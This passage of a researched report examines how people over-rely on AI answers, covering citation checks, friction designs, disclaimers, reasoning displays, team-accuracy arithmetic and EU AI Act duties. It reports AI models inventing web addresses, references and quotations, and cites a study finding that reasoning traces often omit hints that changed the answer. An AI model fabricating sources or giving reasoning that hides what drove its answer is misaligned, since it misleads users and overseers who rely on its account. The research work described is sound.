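More web searching did not predict higher accuracy, although consulting another AI tool did. The choice of questions probably explains part of the finding about web searching. Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it.

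### What do users do in real conversations?

In real use, many chatbot answers have mentioned evidence without showing it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 real exchanges from two public collections. Each exchange was a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Of these answers, 31.9% appealed to an authority, such as research, experts or an official report, while 1.33% contained a web address.

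The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. Software detected the appeals by matching phrases, and a small audit found that only about two thirds of the matches were genuine. Correcting for this lowers the share with appeals from 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. The records also omit some of what users saw. Perplexity, a search assistant that displays its sources, had web addresses in only 0.5% of its recorded answers. The conversations end in 2025, so newer products may link to sources more often.

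Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers they replied to. Questioning includes asking for a source or writing "Are you sure?", while disputing means claiming an error or offering a correction. This figure measures how often users push back within a conversation, not how often they check answers. The logs don't record clicks or outside searches, so a user who looked up an answer and found it correct would count as accepting it without question. Such checks are probably common, given what people told Warren and colleagues about searching online. The figure also leaves out answers that people acted on without replying.

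Asking the same model again is also a weak check, because it may make the same error again. The voter needs the election office's page, or at least the relevant sentence from it.

Biswas and Lin also found that a few conversations accounted for much of the scrutiny. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). The difference may partly reflect how easy errors are to notice, since faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it.

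### How citations fail

A link helps only if it leads to a real page, the page supports the claim, and the reader can find the relevant passage without too much work.

Models sometimes invent the web pages they cite. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten commercial models and research agents. They counted an address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. Depending on the model or agent, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open, and 3% to 13% were counted as invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may once have existed.

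On questions written by experts in 32 fields, 4.2% of the web addresses that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited did not open, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini also cited the fewest sources per question, so citing more sources did not make each one more reliable. For Claude, the figure was higher in medicine and health care, at 17.4%. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

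Products can catch dead links automatically. When Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool that tests each address, the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocks automated visits or requires payment. About nine in ten of the 600 unclassified links that were examined more closely appeared to work. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already been flagged.

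References without links are harder to check. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of the academic references they produced were invalid, depending on the model. Letting the models search online did not consistently help. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented references from those that list a real paper with the wrong authors, year or other details. A reader who searches for such a paper may find it and conclude that the whole reference is correct.

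Experts miss invented references too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a work that does not exist. The people who wrote and reviewed these papers knew the field and had a professional reason to check, so a product shouldn't count on casual users to find invented sources.

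A real page may also fail to support the claim next to it. Suppose the assistant tells the voter that the deadline is 5 October and links to the election office. The link works, but the page gives 5 October as the deadline for registering by post, and the voter wants to register online. A tool that only checks whether links work would miss this error. Researchers measure the problem with *citation recall*, the share of claims that their cited sources support. According to *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), current "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations, do poorly on this measure.

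These systems divide the work among several agents, and a citation can go wrong as material passes between them. An agent may rely on a claim that arrived without a source, leave the source out of its own text, or cite only some of the pages that the claim needs. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces early errors in the two systems with stronger models mainly to made-up content, and errors by the agent in charge of the whole report mainly to faulty citation. In the system with smaller models, made-up content was a problem at every stage. With better models, users may therefore see more claims that have some basis but link to the wrong page.

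### Why a quoted excerpt makes checking cheaper

Checking a sound citation may still take more effort than the reader is willing to spend. The cost-benefit account in the previous section suggests a simple rule. Suppose a claim is wrong with probability e, acting on the error would cost the user L seconds, and a check takes c seconds and always reveals the error. Checking then saves time on average if

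e × L > c

If one claim in ten is wrong and each error wastes five minutes, checking a claim saves 0.1 × 300 = 30 seconds on average, before subtracting the time the check takes. Opening a page and finding the right passage might take 60 seconds, so a check is only worthwhile if it is faster, such as reading a quoted sentence next to the claim, which might take ten. The slower check is still worthwhile for the voter, who could lose the chance to vote.

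An excerpt saves time because the reader doesn't have to load the page, search it and decide which passage the assistant meant. It also makes a mismatch between claim and source easier to see. If the sentence "Applications by post must arrive by 5 October" appears beside the claim, the voter who wants to register online can spot the problem without leaving the answer. The fact-checking experiment supports keeping sources close to the answer, since nearly everyone opened documents that were in the same window.

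There is less evidence that excerpts change what people do with an answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that showed the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less with this display than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. Several participants edited little because they were short of time, which may have hidden an effect, and a test this small could also have missed a moderate change.

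When a product shows excerpts, the model can also invent quotations. Rao and colleagues list quoted text that doesn't appear on the cited page as a separate kind of failure. A product can prevent this by having ordinary software copy the excerpt from the page, or by checking that the model's quotation matches the page word for word. An exact quotation can still mislead if the next sentence contains an exception, so readers also need a link that opens the page at that passage.

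### When an answer is available, few people say "I don't know"

Checking is useful only if people are willing to leave a question open when they can't confirm an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could ask an AI for advice on each question, and in the last experiment the advice appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

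These are the shares of questions that people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: prepared advice on request | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
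| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with AI must therefore have missed questions they could have answered correctly on their own. In the second experiment, which measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

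Putting money at stake made people somewhat more careful, but those with AI still lost money. In the third experiment, participants with AI and money at stake answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. They lost an average of about 6 cents per question. Participants without AI lost about half a cent, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions so that the advice would be wrong. They asked about details that rarely appear in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered incorrectly. Stronger models often answered most of the same questions correctly. The result therefore doesn't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use. With a reliable assistant, saying "I don't know" less often would usually be sensible. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether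 people decline to answer more often when the advice is usually right.

### Making people think before they accept

One way to keep users from accepting an answer too quickly is to add a step before they accept it. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt snap judgements, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

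Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a warning when its confidence was low. Others used one of three designs with an extra step. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, commit to their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The results for identifying the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Extra step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
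| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The extra steps reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy, probably because people also benefited less from good suggestions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the figures imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. When the AI was wrong, people who used it with the extra steps still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

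The steps had other drawbacks. Participants rated the systems with them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were also lower, but not significantly. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. The steps also seemed to help people who enjoy demanding thinking more than others. On the complete task, including the replacement, accuracy on the AI's errors rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

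A fixed delay also adds the same wait to every answer, however reliable the system is. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, someone who asks it 20 questions a day will get one wrong answer a day on average. A 30-second delay would give them a better chance of catching that error, but they would wait ten minutes a day in total. Asking users to answer first is useful in fewer cases. A teacher can grade an essay before seeing the AI's grade, but a voter who asks for a deadline usually has no answer to give.

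### Disclaimers and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared several such measures on advice from the language model GPT-4o. Its 400 participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answers before seeing the advice, which was deliberately wrong about half the time. One group saw plain advice. Each of the other groups saw advice with a fixed reminder to verify the information, advice with improbable words highlighted, or an argument that left the final answer for the reader to work out.

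These are the LSAT results for cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's:

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Did not follow wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |

Highlights and hidden answers made people more resistant to wrong advice. They may also have made people more resistant to right advice, but that effect could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice. This is weak evidence for disclaimers, because the experiment had only two LSAT questions, the effect did not appear with the jars, and it was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a study that made many comparisons. None of the interventions significantly changed people's accuracy on either task.

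Leaving out the answer had the clearest drawbacks. In the jar task, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many ignored the advice instead. The share who moved towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate. They rated all three variants as less helpful than plain advice.

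A disclaimer takes almost no effort to read, which may be its main advantage. But this one appeared only a few times in a session of about ten minutes. People who see the same sentence under every answer for months may stop noticing it, as hospital staff do with alarms that go off too often.

### Questions from the assistant

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people examined an assistant's answer less carefully when it asked them clarifying questions, though such questions might be expected to make people think harder about what they need. Users tend to like these questions, and asking about a person's preferences can help the assistant give a more suitable answer.

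In one study, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half received a recommendation immediately. Every task came with written requirements. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements for its task, and the other two each broke one.

| | No questions | Two questions |
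|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% |

The difference in opening sources could be due to chance, but the other three differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations, both sound and faulty, by similar amounts, much as people did with explanations. They were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their trust in the assistant did not change.

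Errors were especially easy to miss when they concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. Suppose a user needs a smart lock within a week and says they want to install it themselves. The assistant recommends a lock they can install, but it takes two weeks to arrive. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the assistant had not asked about the topic. They also described the error less often when asking for changes (23%, compared with 37%). Seeing their preference met may have led them to assume the rest of the paragraph was right too.

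Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations suited these users better. The study tested the questions and the better fit together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A product could keep the benefit and reduce the risk by repeating the user's requirements next to the recommendation, with the relevant evidence for each one, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this design. In the lock example, "within one week" would appear beside "delivery in two weeks".

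### Conversational tone and a button for checking

A conversational style can also make people less likely to doubt an answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a health assistant a question. The assistant always gave false information, in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. People found the highly conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

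The study by Yazan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their warm chatbot gave the same content as their neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Making the tone more neutral is therefore one of the few measures that could reduce overreliance without asking users to do anything, although they may enjoy the product less.

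Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Participants saw a small warning icon, a button they had to press to continue, a button they could press to check the answer, or none of these. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source in 26% of cases. A single button beside the answer may seem like less work than a list of pages, but the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

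People who pressed the optional button may already have had doubts, so the button may not have caused all of the fall in their trust. Because the information was always false, the experiment can't show whether the button would also make people doubt true answers. In a real product, the check would make mistakes. If it missed a contradiction and reported that a wrong answer had passed, users might trust that answer more than they would have without the button.

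### When should the system decline to answer?

A system can also withhold an answer that is too likely to be wrong. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs L points, and no answer is worth 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L, so the system should answer only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the confidence threshold for showing an answer is 80%. Take the assistant from the first section, which marks half of its 100 answers as 90% confident and half as 70% confident. Withholding the less confident half would prevent 15 of its 20 errors but also deny users 35 right answers. If a right answer counts as 1 point and an error as −4, those 50 answers are worth 35 − 60 = −25 points, so it is better to withhold them. If an error counts as −2, they are worth 35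 − 30 = 5 points, so it is better to show them. The rule depends on calibrated confidence, and it can't stop errors that the model makes with high confidence.

The calculation also assumes that users accept every answer they see. If they could easily check a doubtful answer, showing it with an excerpt would keep many of the 35 right answers. But the film experiments suggest that people seldom stay undecided once they see an answer. Withholding a doubtful answer is therefore safer when an error would be serious and users have no practical way to check.

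Users object more often when an assistant declines to answer. In the information-seeking conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, the odds that users would dispute a response instead of accepting it were 2.9 times as high after a refusal as after other responses. These refusals include requests that a model declined for safety reasons, so the figure doesn't measure how people react to an honest "I don't know". Users may accept a refusal more readily if it tells them where to look. The voter's assistant could say that it found no current deadline and link to the election office's registration page, which gives the voter somewhere to check without suggesting a date.

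## When does more transparency make the human-AI team perform worse?

Measures that slow users down or show them the AI's uncertainty tend to make them reject more wrong answers, but often more right ones too. Explanations often make users accept more of both. Whether either change improves the final answers depends on how often the AI is right.

### The arithmetic of team accuracy

Suppose an AI answers questions that each have one right answer. Let p be the share it gets right, a the user's agreement with correct advice, and r the user's error recovery. The user can end up with the right answer by adopting a right answer from the AI, which happens on a share p × a of the questions, or by replacing a wrong one, which happens on a share (1 − p) × r. Both can't happen on the same question, so the shares add up:

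team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

For example, user B in the first section worked with an assistant that was right 80% of the time. B accepted 97.5% of its right answers and corrected 60% of its wrong ones, so B's accuracy was 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, ten points above the assistant's.

By the same formula, a new display that changes agreement with correct advice by Δa and error recovery by Δr changes team accuracy by p × Δa + (1 − p) × Δr. If the AI is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9), losing one point of agreement with correct advice cancels out a nine-point gain in error recovery.

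Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report both rates for the picture puzzles described earlier, on which the AI was right 60% of the time. For students who saw written explanations and for those who saw a probability for each option, the formula gives:

explanations: 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2% = 57.0%

probabilities: 0.6 × 75.8% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 60.5%

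Explanations led by 8.4 points on agreement with correct advice, and probabilities led by 21.3 points on error recovery. The two displays would do equally well if

p × 8.4 = (1 − p) × 21.3

which gives p = 21.3 / (21.3 + 8.4), or about 72%. With a more accurate AI, explanations would come out ahead:

| AI alone | Team with explanations | Team with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
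| 72% | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 70.6% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 77.4% | 72.0% |

Only the 60% row comes from the experiment. The others assume that students would have kept accepting and correcting answers at the same rates.

If the AI were right 90% of the time, both teams would do much worse than the AI alone. A team beats the AI only if it corrects more wrong answers than it rejects right ones ((1 − p) × r > p × (1 − a)). With the rates from the puzzles, the team shown probabilities would beat the AI only if the AI were right less than about 61% of the time, and the team shown explanations only if it were right less than about 51% of the time. At 90%, correcting more errors would not be enough, because students who rejected 24.2% of the right answers would reach only 78.2% accuracy even if they corrected every error.

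The law-school questions from the same study involve no such trade-off. Both rates were better with the AI's own explanations than with any other display, so those explanations would be the best choice at any level of AI accuracy. But students with those rates would outperform the AI alone only if it was right less than about 81% of the time.

The formula also explains why the simple rule that Cohen and colleagues applied to the puzzles did well. Accepting the AI's answer whenever its leading option was far ahead raised agreement with correct advice from 75.8% to 95.0% and lowered error recovery only from 37.5% to 31.2%. Most of the available improvement therefore came from accepting correct answers that students had rejected.

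The same calculation explains why the extra steps in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues hardly changed overall accuracy. The steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right, so the two effects cancel out when the AI is right 19 / (19 + 5), or about 79%, of the time. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, just below that point.

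The break-even point of 72% for the puzzles is only an illustration, because the differences between the displays were not statistically significant for either agreement or recovery. If the students who saw probabilities had corrected 22 of the 80 wrong answers instead of 30, the break-even point would have fallen to about 57%, and explanations would have outperformed probabilities at the accuracy the researchers tested.

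The rates would also change with the AI's accuracy. People who see an AI succeed more often will probably accept more of its answers, which raises agreement with correct advice and lowers error recovery. A more accurate AI's errors may also be harder to spot, as Zhu and colleagues found when they used language models as judges. A display that improved results with one model can therefore make them worse after an upgrade.

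### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

People can add the most to a team when they have information the AI lacks. For example, a doctor has seen the patient, and a manager has met the job applicant. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people use such knowledge less when they see a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it produces before its answer. Several chatbots now show these traces, usually in shortened form.

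The 752 participants played hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had only scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting a candidate. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. In the formula that determined which candidates were good hires, personality fit had more weight than either education or experience.

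One group saw only the recommendation, after a short wait with the message "AI is thinking". A second group also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs. Participants earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, but did not learn which decisions were correct.

| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
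| Agreed with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy between the two halves | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

With the extra score, all three groups agreed with the AI less and became much more accurate. But both changes were smaller for people who saw reasoning, and both differences from the group without reasoning were statistically significant. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to agreement, so shortening it may not solve the problem.

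A smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean worse final decisions. According to Chen and colleagues, the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI and the participants had the same information. The groups that saw reasoning may therefore have started higher and had less room to improve.

The paper gives figures for the rises in accuracy but shows the final levels only in a chart. The agreement rates give a rough limit on how much of the smaller rise with reasoning could be due to a higher starting accuracy. Every decision was either "hire" or "don't hire", so switching from disagreeing with the AI to agreeing makes a wrong decision right or a right one wrong. In the first half, three paragraphs of reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points. If the reasoning affected accuracy only through this extra agreement, it could have raised starting accuracy by at most 2.0 points,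 which would require the AI to be right in every extra case. Accuracy rose 3.2 points less with reasoning, so that group would still have finished about 1.2 points below the group without it. If the AI was right in three quarters of the extra cases, the group with reasoning would have started 1.0 point higher and finished 2.2 points lower.

By this estimate, higher starting accuracy explains only part of the result. The estimated loss in final accuracy is one to three points, small enough that some of it could be chance. Participants who saw the longest reasoning still got more than four fifths of the benefit that the others got from their extra knowledge, so "crowds out" in the paper's title is rather strong.

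The order of the task may have increased the effect. Everyone first judged 20 candidates without the extra score, and agreed with the AI about nine times in ten. People who have formed a habit of agreeing might be more likely to keep doing so than people who have had their own information from the start. The participants also weren't judging real applicants, and experienced recruiters might have more confidence in what they learn at an interview.

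The "reasoning" also differed from what the model had originally written. Gemini's full trace was too long to read, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. They asked for a long version that gave three reasons for the final decision, in the first person, as if the model were working it out at that moment. They also asked for a short extract with a clear decision, and ruled out endings such as "difficult to decide". Raw traces often include second thoughts and changes of direction, which might have warned readers that a decision was close. The experiment shows the effect of a tidy, one-sided summary like those in many products, but not the effect of a full trace.

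One of these summaries recommended rejecting a candidate because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and better education. That argument was reasonable given the two scores the AI had. Readers checking it would have found no mistake, because the problem was the score it left out.

### Readers notice false steps more often than missing ones

Missing information is hard to notice even for people who are looking for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a situation, and one piece of a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers first checked the reasoning for errors, then left some of it unchanged and introduced a single type of error into the rest, by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

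Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
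| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the sound reasoning, so some of the detections in the other rows were probably guesses. Subtracting this rate leaves about 24 percentage points for missing steps and more than 50 for contradictions and inventions. Some participants may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to state.

A trace could easily leave out a step that the voter who wants to register needs to know. Suppose it says that the election office accepts registrations until 12 October, that today is 8 October, and that the voter therefore has four days left. Each statement is true, but the trace omits that forms sent by post must arrive by 5 October. A voter who plans to post the form has already missed the deadline, and nothing in the trace looks wrong.

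In Park and colleagues' study, people who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12, almost as high as people who had read sound reasoning. This fits the idea that people who overlook a flaw rely on the answer as if the flaw were not there. But it doesn't show whether the missed error or the trust came first, because people who already agreed with a verdict may have read the reasoning less carefully.

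The tone of the reasoning also affected how often participants reported errors. They reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the text used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% when it used words such as "definitely" and "clearly". Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages are so low that they must include cases where the reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may have reduced false alarms as well as real detections.

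Asking another model to check the trace would help with some errors more than others. Park and colleagues gave six models the same task, and the models found 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. A prompt that asked specifically about missing premises raised detection of missing steps to 90%, but the checker then also reported an error in half of the sound reasoning. Missing steps were also the most common error in the models' own unaltered reasoning.

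No group in the experiment saw the verdicts without reasoning, so the results show that people miss many flaws in reasoning, but not whether seeing it made them judge the verdicts better or worse. The questions were also moral, and people can reasonably disagree with a moral verdict however good the argument is. A flawed step in a calculation or program might be easier to notice, because the result often fails visibly.

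### Does the trace show what led to the answer?

A reasoning trace can be free of errors and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful trace should have mentioned it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

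Both models date from early 2025, and hints of this kind are rare in ordinary questions, so these rates can't be applied directly to current products. They do show that a trace may leave out something that changed the answer. Summarizing the trace for display can change the account further. In the hiring experiment, for instance, the model gave three supporting reasons because the prompt asked for three, whether or not it had needed them all.

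Someone checking a single answer can ignore how the model found it, as in Fok and Weld's maze example, but someone who wants to predict the system's behaviour on the next question needs to know how it reached this one. For example, an assistant might recommend rejecting a job applicant and produce a trace that lists only a lack of experience. If the applicant's address also influenced the recommendation, a manager who trusts the trace will not realise that other applicants from the same area may be at a disadvantage.

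### Do people and AI usually do better together?

For several years, the best summary of the evidence on human-AI teams was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. Teams also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better.

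The formula at the start of this section helps explain the losses in decision tasks. When the AI is usually right, people have few errors to correct and many right answers to reject by mistake. But a team that does worse than the AI alone may still do far better than people without it. In the puzzle experiment, students with AI were more than twice as accurate as those without it, although most of the groups with AI were less accurate than the AI alone. So whether the team did worse depends on the alternative. A company that could let the AI decide alone should compare the team with the AI. A voter, who will make the decision in any case, should compare deciding with the AI to deciding without it.

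The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's chatbots. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) still describes the same pattern, with losses in judgement and decisions and gains in creating content and working out what problem to solve. But that review summarises earlier research, so it does not independently confirm that the pattern holds for current models.

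More recent experiments include clear exceptions, such as the students who beat the AI on law-school questions with the help of its explanations. Teams also did well in the quiz tournament run by Gor and colleagues. The human players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. Humans working with two AI teammates were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% that someone would have reached by always knowing which of the two AIs to believe.

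These teams more often ignored good advice than followed bad advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI offered a right one, they failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When their first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one 1.7% of the time. The published rates correspond to about 39 cases of ignoring good advice and 11 of following bad advice.

Agreement from a single AI teammate led teams to miss many right answers. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one. Teams missed the right answer in about 20 of these cases (64.5%), which made up half of all the missed opportunities. A product that shows a second model's opinion could cause the same problem, because a user who has guessed wrong may take one matching answer as confirmation.

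The two rates call for some caution because the paper bases them on 998 and 666 cases, which add up to more than the study's 1,440 decisions. That shouldn't happen, since a team can't start a question both right and wrong. The 1.7% also leaves out much of what earlier sections counted as overreliance, because it covers only teams that abandoned a right answer, not teams that had no good answer and accepted a wrong one. Players had no answer or were unsure in 50.7% of cases, and then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. By a rough calculation, unsure teams accepted a wrong answer in about one in eight of all decisions, though they often had no better answer of their own.

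Every team in the tournament saw confidence scores and explanations, so the results also don't show that these displays caused the teams' success. The players could confer again before answering and see how their AI teammates performed from round to round, either of which may have helped. When the two AI systems disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The researchers had also commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, giving each more room to correct the other.

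Players sometimes trusted the explanations for poor reasons. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation. The best predictors of whether an AI answer was right included a language model's ratings of how coherent the explanation's reasoning was and how well it showed an understanding of the question. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations and words shared with the question. Only one feature, whether the explanation pointed to evidence in the question, was among the best predictors of both accuracy and trust. Explanations that cited particular clues were also associated with a 12% increase in players abandoning wrong answers. A display can therefore make a team perform worse if it adds quotations or other material that looks like evidence but doesn't bear on the answer.

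### Reasons for transparency other than accuracy

A display that doesn't improve decisions may still be worth having, because some people need an explanation for other purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the European Union's law on AI, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. This can make it hard to tell whether the system has treated someone unfairly, for example when they apply for a job or a public benefit. People who don't know the reasons for a decision also have little basis for challenging it.

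Explanations can also help establish who was responsible for an error. If a company wrongly rejects an applicant, the fault might lie with the AI's recommendation, the data it received, or a manager who ignored the interview, and each has a different remedy. Without a record of the AI's inputs and recommendation, the company and the software's developer can easily blame each other.

These purposes can justify some loss of accuracy. Suppose a company shows its managers the AI's reasoning, and this causes 20 additional wrong decisions per 1,000 applications. Showing the reasoning would make up for these errors if applicants could also use it to overturn more than 20 wrong decisions that would otherwise have stood. That would be hard to achieve, because people who were wrongly accepted wouldn't appeal, and neither would many who were wrongly rejected.

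The company can often avoid this loss in performance. The hiring experiment tested reasoning that managers read before deciding, but a rejected applicant needs an explanation afterwards, when it can no longer affect how the manager uses the interview. The company could show the manager a short recommendation and keep a fuller record for answering complaints. The main objection is that the manager is also responsible for the decision, and can't take real responsibility for a recommendation without seeing what it was based on. Listing the information the AI used might meet much of that need without three paragraphs of argument.

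Such a list also avoids the problem of unfaithful traces. Ordinary software can record that the AI received scores for education and experience but none for the interview, and this record is true however the model reached its recommendation. An applicant who did well in the interview could use it to challenge the decision, whereas a fluent argument about past hiring decisions might never mention the interview.

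### What EU law requires in December 2026

Product teams have some legal obligations regardless of what their experiments show. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A few days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed several of the Act's other duties. The amendment kept the general starting date for the transparency duties, with one limited exception, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

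| Duty | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Yes, and since 2 December 2026 also for systems that were on the market before August |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| Meet the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | No, from 2 August 2028 |

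The postponed dates and the December deadline for older systems come from the amended law, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that older systems get extra time only for the marking of generated content, not for the duties of companies whose systems deal directly with people.

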